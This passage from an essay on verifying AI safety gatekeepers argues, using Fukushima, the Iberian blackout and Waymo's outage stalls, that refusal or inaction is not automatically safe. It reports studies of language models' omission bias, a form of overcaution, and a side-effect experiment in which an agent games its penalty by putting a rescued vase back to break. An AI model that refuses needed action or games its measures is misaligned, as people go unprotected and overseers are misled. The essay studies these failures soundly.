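where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of operation, the fraction is about 6 per cent one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. A reactor that produces 2,000 megawatts of heat at full power, to take a round figure, still produces about 20 megawatts an hour after it has shut down. This would boil away nearly 8 litres of cold water every second.

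Most of the cooling systems needed electricity, either to run or for their controls, and the earthquake had cut the plant off from the outside grid. Emergency diesel generators started automatically, and for most of an hour the plant responded as designed. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls, built for a tsunami of at most 5.5 metres, kept it out. Some ten minutes later, at roughly 15:36, a second wave 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site.

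The water wrecked the pumps that cooled most of the diesel generators, and it flooded the lower floors of buildings that housed generators and switchgear. Only one of the thirteen emergency generators kept running, at Unit 6. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. They were designed to last eight hours without it by relying on batteries, but Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power within another 10 to 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors, and they had no procedures for losing both alternating current and battery power.

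The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated, the fuel melted, and all three containment vessels were breached, according to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics research centre in Trieste. The plant's operator, TEPCO, attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors. A reactor reaches cold shutdown only when its water is below 100°C, and to get it there, operators must keep injecting coolant, lowering the pressure and removing heat.

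The automatic shutdown at Fukushima worked, cutting the heat by more than nine-tenths within seconds. But a reactor that has just shut down is not yet safe, so a proof that the chain reaction would always stop in an earthquake would have been correct without showing that the plant was safe. The plant had several layers of fallback after the shutdown, but the second wave, which lay outside W in the terms of the simplex proof, disabled almost all of them at once because they stood on the same low ground.

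### The Iberian blackout, 2025

At Fukushima, the fallback failed because equipment broke. On 28 April 2025, electrical equipment across Spain disconnected to protect itself, which helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises their conclusion that many interacting factors caused the collapse, the first of its kind in Europe.

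The problem was excessive voltage. In an alternating-current network, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. A grid operator therefore needs enough equipment that responds to rising voltage by absorbing reactive power.

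Much of the Spanish equipment did not respond. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage, so their absorption fell when their output did. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, which had no financial consequence under those rules. Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

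Earlier that half hour, the Spanish and French operators had dealt with two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the European grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the full report, reports that the operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds.

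| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | The voltage rises at many points as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
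| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Overvoltage protection works like a veto held by a single plant. Above a set voltage, the plant disconnects, which is a safe state for its own equipment. In Spain, each disconnection removed absorption that had helped hold the grid's voltage down, so the voltage rose and caused the next disconnection. Schneider showed that several monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. Similarly, each protective device in Spain could keep its own plant away from dangerous voltages while the grid collapsed, because no device enforced a policy that covered the grid.

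Bad settings made this worse. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on lines that other European countries keep below 420, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left almost no room between permitted operation and disconnection. Some plants disconnected below the voltage they should have tolerated, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. It is hard to say how much better the grid would have done with correct settings, partly because some smaller plants, with a combined output of 208 MW, reduced their output quickly or disconnected for reasons the investigators could not establish.

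Authority to act is useful only if it covers the action that the situation requires. In the Iberian blackout, both countries' automatic schemes for disconnecting customers worked as designed but could not stop the cascade. They were built for falling frequency, and disconnecting customers does not absorb excess reactive power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia, which more spinning machinery would have provided.

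Here, that action was controlling the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but they don't establish that the idle shunt reactors alone would have been enough. Staff had 57 seconds between the first rise and the disconnection near Granada, and another 19 seconds before the much larger loss near Badajoz. Among other measures, the panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, wind and solar plants that respond to voltage, and protection settings that keep plants connected through short spikes. In June 2025, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had asked for all generators to control voltage and for a review of protection settings. It had an interest in directing attention to the generators, but the panel agreed with it on these two points.

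### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

Stopping is the standard example of a safe fallback for a car. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested whether stopping was safe for Waymo's driverless taxis. The outage left 130,000 customers without power at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

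The cars could drive through junctions where the lights were out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, but that a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them. Some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion on already overloaded streets.

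In this arrangement, the car must wait where it is until someone approves it to proceed. For one car at one junction, waiting a few seconds is harmless. The designers had apparently not planned for a single event that would make many cars need approval at once and also fill the streets they were blocking. Stopped taxis also blocked other taxis. Stanford CIS observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

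In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many cars stopped or how long they waited, and it attributes most of the gridlock to the power cut and the disabled traffic lights. It describes a backlog but doesn't mention lost connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car that has lost its connection can't get an answer, however many people are on duty. The article also warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could obstruct the streets in an earthquake or a fire.

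During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in stages. A parked car is much safer than one waiting at a junction, but it has to drive to where it parks, and pulling over can injure someone, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023. As a lasting fix, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This lets the cars act more often without waiting for confirmation. Whether this is safer overall depends on how often the confirmations caught mistakes, which Waymo doesn't disclose.

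### Making inaction safe

Engineers can also change the machine so that doing nothing becomes harmless. An early example, described by the IAEA, was the isolation condenser in Unit 1 at Fukushima. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in tanks of cold water outside the containment vessel, where it condensed and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The water in the tanks boiled and carried the heat into the atmosphere. This kind of cooling is passive because it relies on gravity and boiling instead of pumps.

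Passive cooling works only until the water runs out. The tanks at Unit 1 held enough for eight hours, after which somebody had to refill them. By the decay-heat formula given earlier, a reactor with a full power of 2,000 megawatts would boil away roughly 180 tonnes of cold water in its first eight hours and about 900 tonnes in three days. The tanks have to stand high enough for the condensed steam to run down into the reactor, so a plant that can go three days without a refill has to support several hundred tonnes of water high in a building that may have to withstand an earthquake. After three days, the fuel would still be producing more than 6 megawatts of heat.

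The builders also give up some control. When Unit 1 lost outside power, both loops of its isolation condenser started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them, as their procedures required, to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. The operators then used one loop to keep the cooling within the prescribed range. This was sensible, but it made a passive system depend on operators switching it on and off. After the flood, they had no working instruments to show whether the safety systems were running, and the core of Unit 1 melted like the other two. A passive system without an off switch would have avoided this problem, but its rapid cooling might do damage on an ordinary day.

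A veto-only gatekeeper could refuse every command to a shut-down reactor for eight hours and still keep its guarantee if the reactor had passive cooling that nobody could interrupt. Comparable measures exist for other systems, and they also have drawbacks in normal operation. A grid operator that keeps its voltage well below the point where plants disconnect gives up part of its operating range. The owner of the small grid's battery has to leave two of its three units unsold on every day without a breakdown. A taxi company could keep its cars off streets where they would have nowhere to pull over, but it would carry fewer passengers.

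Many measures that seem to make inaction safe depend on something else acting, as a grid's automatic reserves do. When engineers set a shunt reactor to connect itself as the voltage rises, they give a simpler device the authority to act. They have to verify that device too, because it can fail to respond or respond at the wrong moment. This can still be worthwhile, since a relay that responds to a single measurement is far easier to analyse than an AI controller for a whole grid. In Spain, however, many of the simple devices had the wrong settings, and nobody found out until the voltage rose.

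## How the definition of harm treats inaction

If a safety specification counts only the harm that a controller adds to what would have happened anyway, a controller that never acts will pass it, even on a power grid that would collapse without intervention. Both of ARIA's theses use such a specification as an example.

### ARIA's sample specification

In the first thesis, Dalrymple illustrates what a formal specification might look like with a limit on the harm an AI controller may cause. In slightly simplified notation, the limit is

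P( ∃v: Harmed(v, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ) < 1/10,000.

Each ω is one way that everything unknown could turn out, including the weather, breakdowns and attacks. For each ω, the world model can be run twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with DoNothing in its place. Harmed(v, …) is true if person v is harmed in that run, as the engineers have defined harm. ∃v means "there is a person v", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and P is the probability over all possible ω. The formula therefore requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed with the controller in charge but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing.

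The comparison with DoNothing is useful because people in any large city get hurt every day for reasons unrelated to the grid. Without the comparison, all these injuries would count against the controller, and no controller could pass.

If the AI controller itself does nothing, the two runs are identical, so for any ω, no one can come to harm in one run but not in the other. The probability is therefore exactly zero, however many people die in both runs. This holds for every world model, so the errors that weaken other guarantees can't weaken this one. A veto-only gatekeeper that refuses every command also reduces the probability to zero for any controller.

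In the second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann still gives a limit on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of a specification.

### A defender that fails and an idle controller that passes

In this invented example, attacks on a city's computer networks have a 1 per cent chance of harming someone each year. An AI defender would cut this to 0.1 per cent, but its own interventions, such as disconnecting a clinic by mistake, would have a 0.02 per cent chance of harming someone.

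Over a million simulated years, attacks harm someone in 10,000 years if the controller is idle. With the defender, attacks harm someone in 1,000 years and the defender harms someone in another 200, so the total risk falls from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent a year.

If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies per year, it allows fewer than 100 years in a million in which the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The defender does so in about 200, so it fails. The formula doesn't count the 9,000 years in which it prevented harm. The idle controller passes with a score of zero. A controller that stopped no attacks and caused such harm in 90 of the million years would also pass.

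The formula doesn't rule out every protective action, because it matters whether the people harmed would have been harmed anyway. Suppose the acting gatekeeper from the earlier illustration disconnects customers after a power station fails. If the whole grid would otherwise have gone dark, those customers would have lost power anyway, so the formula counts no harm. It does count harm to customers the gatekeeper disconnects because a faulty sensor showed a false drop in frequency.

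### Adding a requirement to succeed

Dalrymple could reply that this formula is only part of what would have to be proved about a controller. In his thesis, he also foresees specifications of task success. For the defender, one might be that the probability of an attack harming someone must stay below 0.2 per cent a year.

The idle controller now fails because it leaves the risk at 1 per cent. The defender meets the new requirement, with a risk of 0.1 per cent, but still fails because it breaks the limit on harm. Adding a requirement can't readmit a controller that has already failed another one. The city stays undefended until someone relaxes the limit or builds a defender that does less than half as much harm.

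Engineers could instead look for the most protective controller that stays within the limit. One solution is to switch the same defender on for a randomly chosen 49 per cent of the time. If its benefits and harms both shrink in proportion, its chance of harming someone is 0.0098 per cent a year, just within the limit. The total risk is then about 0.57 per cent, nearly five times the risk with the defender always on.

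The thesis allows another solution. The stakeholder groups that decide on deployment must make sure that expected benefits exceed risks, so they would presumably approve the defender, and they could raise the limit to allow it. The protection would then come from their decision to change the specification.

Dalrymple acknowledged the general problem in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He called paralysis, where the "AI system does nothing", the most likely failure mode of his approach. He added that some valuable tasks can probably be specified without causing it, such as building robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or existing structures. That seems right, but a strict limit on the harm these robots add is much less of a problem, because nobody is left exposed to an attack if they sit idle.

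### Other standards

An absolute bound limits bad outcomes whatever their cause. A deadline obligation requires the system to respond within a fixed time of an attack, and no veto can enforce it. A third standard compares the AI with competent human operators. The table applies these standards to the two controllers, assuming that human operators would hold the total risk to 0.3 per cent a year.

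| Standard | Idle controller | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Harms someone whom inaction would have spared: below 0.01% | passes (0) | fails (0.02%) |
| The same limit, plus attack risk below 0.2% | fails | fails |
| Total risk below 0.2% | fails (1%) | passes (0.12%) |
| Isolates the attacked network within ten minutes | fails | passes if it is fast enough |
| Total risk no higher than with human operators | fails (1% against 0.3%) | passes (0.12% against 0.3%) |
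| Harms someone whom human operators would have spared: below 0.01% | fails (at least 0.7%) | fails (about 0.02% or more) |

The last two rows both use human operators as the baseline, but the defender passes only one of them. Replacing DoNothing with a human operator in Dalrymple's formula is enough to exclude the idle controller. The defender still fails, because the formula counts individual people who are worse off and doesn't offset them against those who are better off. The defender passes only if the specification also compares totals.

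An absolute bound is the simplest of these standards, but a controller can fail it because of events it may be unable to influence. If attacks become ten times as frequent, the same defender leaves a risk of about 1 per cent and fails, although it prevents more harm than before. Engineers must also estimate how often attackers will strike, which is much harder than estimating how often a machine breaks down. If the bound is as strict as the original 1 in 10,000, neither controller passes.

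A deadline obligation doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen, because it applies only after an attack has begun. Dalrymple's thesis already provides a suitable form. The properties he wants to certify typically require that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a given range. A could be the start of an attack and B the isolation of the network ten minutes later, with a required probability of at least 99 per cent. However, a system can meet this obligation by disconnecting half the city, so the system still needs a limit on harm. The obligation also doesn't apply when an attack doesn't fit the engineers' definition of A.

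The comparison with human operators resembles Dalrymple's plan for judging his programme's demonstrations, which were meant to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. But under this comparison, a controller need only match what people already achieve, which may not be much. In the Iberian blackout, a controller that connected shunt reactors as slowly as the staff did would have met the standard. The engineers would also need to model how operators behave under stress, which is hard to express in probabilities.

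### What counts as doing nothing

The sample formula depends on what DoNothing means, which the thesis doesn't define. For a new grid controller, it might mean that the existing control room keeps running the grid, or that nobody sends any commands, in which case the grid would probably soon fail. Almost everyone would then be harmed in the comparison run, so the new controller could do nearly anything without breaking the limit.

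Researchers met similar problems when they tried to stop learning agents from causing unwanted side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave an agent a reward for its task and subtracted a penalty that grew with the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. They tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

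One way to measure harm is to compare the world with the state in which the agent started. In one test of this approach, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Under two of the three measures of difference tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have changed the world irreversibly.

The second baseline was the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, much like DoNothing in the formula. This solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earned a reward for removing it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing,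 so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact.

The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as damage. None of the agents with this baseline put the vase back.

None of these designs handles a failure to rescue well. If the agent lets the vase break, neither do-nothing baseline penalises it, and it loses only the reward that the designers attached to this particular rescue. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper on the same problem, accepts that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but on principle doesn't count them as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. The starting-state baseline does penalise an agent that lets the vase break, but it also penalises one that lets a person eat, since both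 changes are irreversible and the penalty doesn't account for which of them people want.

The vase experiment also exposes a gap in Dalrymple's formula. Suppose the defender saves a patient from an attack and later harms the same patient by mistake. The formula doesn't count the mistake as harm, because the patient would have come to harm under DoNothing too. Unlike the penalty in the experiment, the formula gives the controller no incentive to harm people it has rescued, but it doesn't protect them either.

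The third baseline would close this gap, but it makes some rescues harder. To catch delayed damage, Krakovna and colleagues compare what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped that action too. Under this test, a surgeon's first incision counts as very harmful, because a patient cut open and then abandoned is worse off than one never cut. The same problem can arise when an agent acts to protect a power grid, if the grid is more fragile halfway through a switching sequence than before it.

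Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness in their own baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. For a power grid, the equivalent would be a description of competent operation, which would again make the human operator the standard.

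### Formal definitions of harm

An outcome that a controller causes isn't always worse than what would have happened otherwise, which raises a further question about harm to people. Two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm in 2022 that differ in how they treat a failure to rescue.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) measures harm against a default action. An action harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under the default. Suppose a lifeguard stays seated while a swimmer drowns. If the default is to stay seated, the lifeguard's action matches the default, so the harm is zero, just as it is for the idle controller. If the default is to swim out, and this would have saved the swimmer, staying seated is harmful. The definition works with either default, so whoever chooses the default decides whether the lifeguard had a duty to swim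 out.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm without a default action. As Richens and colleagues describe it, in simple cases harm is found by comparing the action with every available alternative and taking the comparison that shows the most harm, provided that the person ends up below a threshold called the default utility. The lifeguard could have swum out, and a drowned swimmer is below any sensible threshold, so staying seated was harmful. Without the threshold, anyone who didn't give a rich neighbour a present would be harming the neighbour.

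Under this definition, the idle controller in the invented city no longer scores zero. If it could have stopped an attack and didn't, the victims count. However, only the alternatives that were available matter. A veto-only gatekeeper cannot start a defence, so its refusals harm nobody in this sense. Responsibility shifts to the people who could have installed a defender but chose a veto-only gatekeeper.

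The two definitions also differ when a harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a controller mistakenly cuts a clinic's power a second before an attacker would have done so, with equally bad consequences. Dalrymple's formula doesn't count this as harm, since the clinic's patients would also have been harmed under DoNothing. Beckers and colleagues do count it, because their definition of a cause, set out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), allows other facts to be held as they actually were while the action is changed. The attacker never actually cut the power. If that fact is held fixed and the controller's mistake is removed, the clinic keeps its power, so the mistake was a cause of the harm.

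The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* also excludes cases in which the person would have been worse off without the action. Compared with doing nothing, a gatekeeper that disconnects customers for an hour to save them from a ten-hour blackout doesn't harm them. This seems right for a protective system, but a formula that treats harm as only true or false can't express it unless the engineers grade the harms.

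Richens and colleagues object that, in more complicated cases, the freedom to hold facts fixed leads the definition to label harmless actions as harmful. Their own definition avoids this but depends on a default that someone has to choose. Neither definition settles whether the city should install the defender, because that depends on how much weight to give the harm it prevents and the harm it causes.

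### Harm done and harm allowed

*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, a psychological study, summarises earlier findings that people think it worse to cause harm directly than to allow it passively, and put more blame on those who act. Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction is justified.

A standard argument for treating doing harm as worse than allowing it is the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and distributing the organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though one person would die instead of five. One explanation is that people have a strong claim against being sacrificed for others and a weaker claim to be helped. A specification that compares only total harm would ignore this difference and approve the killing. A second, practical argument is that duties not to harm can all be met at once, if necessary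 by doing nothing, whereas duties to help can conflict and have no obvious end. This makes limits on doing harm attractive for machines, because engineers can always build one that respects them.

A standard argument against the distinction between doing and allowing harm compares two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The second man only allowed a death, yet he hardly seems better than the first, and the victim's loss is the same. If the distinction makes no difference here, its apparent importance elsewhere may come from features that usually accompany it, such as motive or certainty.

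Much of the disagreement over whether causing harm is worse than allowing it concerns bystanders. A lifeguard has taken on the job of rescuing people, so even someone who thinks killing is generally worse than letting die can blame a lifeguard who doesn't try to save a drowning swimmer. An operator that installs a gatekeeper to protect a grid has given it a similar job. Engineers' design choices can also affect whether a controller causes a failure or allows it. They can wire a shunt reactor to connect when the voltage rises unless the controller stops it, or to stay disconnected unless the controller connects it. If the reactor stays disconnected and the voltage rises too far, the controller has caused the failure in the first design but only allowed it in the second.

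A definition of harm can treat harm done as worse than harm allowed and still give harm allowed some weight. In the invented city, the defender prevents 0.9 percentage points of risk and adds 0.02, a ratio of 45 to 1. Someone who thinks harm done is ten times as bad as harm allowed should therefore still install the defender. The idle controller is the better choice only if harm done is more than 45 times as bad. Dalrymple's formula gives harm allowed no weight, which is hard to justify for a system whose job is protection.

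### Language models that prefer inaction

The same question arises when a language model, instead of a formula, decides whether to act. Omission bias is a preference for inaction that ignores the consequences. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 people from a representative American sample. The models and people answered 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

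Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias by comparing versions of the model Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the version trained to be a chatbot was strongly biased, while the version without this training was not. The evidence is limited to one family of models, but it suggests that training a model to behave acceptably in conversation can make it less likely to act.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down humanely only if the driver tells them to. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that thinks the deer should be put down answers "yes" to telling the friend to do it and "no" to objecting.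 A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so its only consistent preference is for not intervening. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both versions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models and found rates of omission bias from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. In all three families where they compared two sizes, the larger model was less biased. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49 per cent in the smaller model and 11 per cent in the larger. Five further models had rates between 6 per cent (GPT-4o) and 25 per cent (GLM-4.6), including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18 per cent.

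These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in a broader set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma from five philosophical positions, and kept only those on which the positions led to opposite choices. In a random sample from all 657 usable dilemmas, the average rate for the eight models was about 17 per cent instead of 30. Most of the tested models are also at least a year old.

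A low rate of omission bias doesn't make a model reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash intervened in both versions of 23 per cent of the dilemmas, the highest rate of action bias of any model. In the averages for the eight models, prompts that reduced one bias tended to increase the other.

| Instruction to the model | Refuses both times | Intervenes both times | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
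| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the opposite default | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The last two instructions made the models considerably worse, although both sound sensible. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a tentative answer first may choose inaction because it is uncertain, then use its reasoning to defend that choice. The averages also hide large differences between models. Stating a principle first helped most models but raised the rate for the small Llama model from 49 to 90 per cent.

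Neither study tested a model that controls equipment, and a refusal in a written dilemma is weak evidence about what a model would do in control of a power grid. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* cautions that a bias can be useful and proposes judging it by how well it performs in the world. A preference for inaction would do little damage in a gatekeeper for a DNA synthesiser, but could do a great deal in one that has to disconnect electricity customers within seconds.

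Dalrymple's sample formula would not reveal the difference, because a model that always refused would score zero in both jobs. Lee and colleagues could detect the bias because they reversed the default and kept the outcomes the same. Engineers could test a gatekeeper similarly by simulating the same emergency twice. In one run, a protective action would start unless the gatekeeper blocked it, and in the other, the gatekeeper would have to start it.

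## What must be proved before a gatekeeper may act

To trust a gatekeeper that can only refuse, engineers have to show that every command it lets through is harmless. For one that can act, they also have to show that it acts when, and only when, the danger is real. And they have to show that its action takes effect in time, averts the danger and does not cause a worse one.

### The obligations side by side

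| What engineers must show | In the grid example | What a proof has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: every permitted command is harmless | No permitted command pushes the frequency below 48.8 Hz | The grid behaves like the world model |
| Intervention: it acts when the danger is real | It notices every loss of a gigawatt | The frequency sensors work |
| It stays quiet otherwise | It disconnects nobody because of a faulty reading | The sensors fail only in the ways the engineers foresaw |
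| The action takes effect in time | The breakers open within 4.8 seconds | The breakers and communication lines are as fast as their ratings |
| The action averts the danger | Disconnecting the chosen customers stops the fall | Those customers are using a gigawatt at that moment |
| The action causes no worse danger | The frequency doesn't shoot up, and no hospital loses power | The world model includes the hospital |

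A proof can cover everything between a sensor reading and a command, because that part is a program. It can also show what the command would do in the world model. But it can't show that the sensor is accurate, that the breaker isn't stuck or that the model is right. A veto also depends on the model, but an intervention depends on more of it, and on sensors and switches working during an emergency.

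The two mandates also differ in what engineers can do when they are unsure. The safety proof for a veto needs an implication in one direction:

command is harmful ⇒ gatekeeper refuses it.

Refusing some harmless commands as well doesn't break this rule, which is why Schneider's monitors stay correct when engineers make them stricter. An intervention needs both directions:

danger is real ⇒ gatekeeper acts, and gatekeeper acts ⇒ danger is real.

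If engineers make the gatekeeper quicker to act, it will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. Making it slower has the opposite effect, so neither choice is the cautious one.

A gatekeeper with imperfect sensors can't satisfy both implications exactly. Suppose it should disconnect customers whenever the frequency is below 49.5 Hz, and its sensor can be wrong by 0.05 Hz either way. A reading of 49.50 Hz could come from a true frequency of 49.48 Hz, when it should act, or 49.52 Hz, when it shouldn't. It must respond the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Engineers have to relax the specification, for instance by accepting either response when the true frequency is between 49.45 and 49.55 Hz.

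Rare errors also add up. A gatekeeper that takes ten readings a second takes about 315 million a year. If one reading in a million falsely shows an emergency, the gatekeeper will needlessly disconnect customers about 315 times a year. Waiting for three alarming readings in a row would almost eliminate random errors and delay the response by only 0.2 seconds. It would not prevent false alarms from a sensor stuck at a low value, because that sensor repeats its error in every reading.

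*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) sets two separate requirements for its monitors, which must prevent incorrect behaviour (soundness) and leave correct behaviour alone (transparency). The monitors watch programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. In each cycle, a controller reads its sensors, computes a response and sends commands. Malware on the controller may forge commands or withhold them. The monitor runs on separate hardware without internet or USB access. It suppresses incorrect commands and sends the correct ones itself when the controller doesn't.

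This design overcomes a limitation of the edit automaton, which inserts nothing once the program stops producing actions. In Lanotte and colleagues' model, every cycle ends with a signal that malware cannot forge or drop, so the monitor has an event to respond to even if the controller has sent no commands. They tested the monitors on a simulated water-treatment plant, with five kinds of malware in the controllers.

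They assume that an attacker's malware may falsify readings inside a controller, but that nobody tampers with the sensors or the network that carries their signals. They also assume that malware never makes a cycle overrun its time limit, since this would stop the controller at once and the attacker supposedly doesn't want that. But an attacker on a power grid might want to stop the controller.

### Reach-avoid certificates

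Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes barrier certificates and "reach-avoid supermartingales". A barrier certificate shows that a system stays out of a forbidden set of states, the kind of guarantee a veto offers. An intervention must also bring the system to a desired state, for example back to a normal frequency. A reach-avoid certificate shows that the system reaches a target set without first entering the forbidden set.

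The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state x, rather like the Lyapunov functions mentioned earlier. To guarantee success with probability at least p, V has to meet four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every state where the system might start
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every forbidden state
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the target and forbidden sets, for some fixed ε > 0

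E stands for the average over everything that might happen in the next step. The last condition therefore requires V to fall on average until the system reaches one of the two sets. (A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average.)

V is never negative, so it can't keep falling on average forever, and the system is certain to end up in one of the two sets. It can reach the forbidden set only if V climbs from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p). The chance of this is at most 1 − p. If it were higher, these cases alone would bring the average of V above 1, but V starts at 1 or less and doesn't rise on average.

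The check can take little work, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a gatekeeper has just disconnected customers and the frequency is 49.4 Hz. The target is 49.8 Hz and the forbidden level is 48.8 Hz. In this invented model, the frequency rises by 0.2 Hz each second with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls by 0.2 Hz. Let x be the number of 0.2 Hz steps below the target, so the system starts at x = 2 and fails at x = 5. A suitable certificate is V(x) = 3^x / 9.

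| Frequency | x | V(x) | Average of V one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz (target) | 0 | 0.11 | |
| 49.6 Hz | 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 49.4 Hz (start) | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 49.2 Hz | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 49.0 Hz | 4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 48.8 Hz (forbidden) | 5 | 27 | |

At the start, for instance, the average value of V one second later is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.87, which is less than 1. V falls on average in all four rows where it must, and it equals 27 at the forbidden level. The frequency therefore recovers with probability at least 1 − 1/27, or 96.3 per cent. The exact probability in this model is 98.5 per cent. An AI system searching for a better certificate might find that using powers of 3.9 instead of 3 raises the guarantee to 98.3 per cent, and a checker could confirm this by redoing the same few multiplications.

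The certificate contains no deadline. V starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.044 a second on average, so the average time until the system reaches either set is at most about 23 seconds. The actual average is about 3 seconds, but even an exact average wouldn't rule out a long wait. To prove that the frequency recovers within ten seconds, engineers would have to add a clock to the state and treat running out of time as a forbidden state.

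Two of the other obligations also lie outside the certificate. It applies only once the customers are off the grid, so it can't show that the gatekeeper was right to disconnect them or that the breakers opened. It covers harmful side effects only if they are in the forbidden set. If that set contains only low frequencies, a gatekeeper could black out half the country and still have a valid certificate.

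### A timing budget

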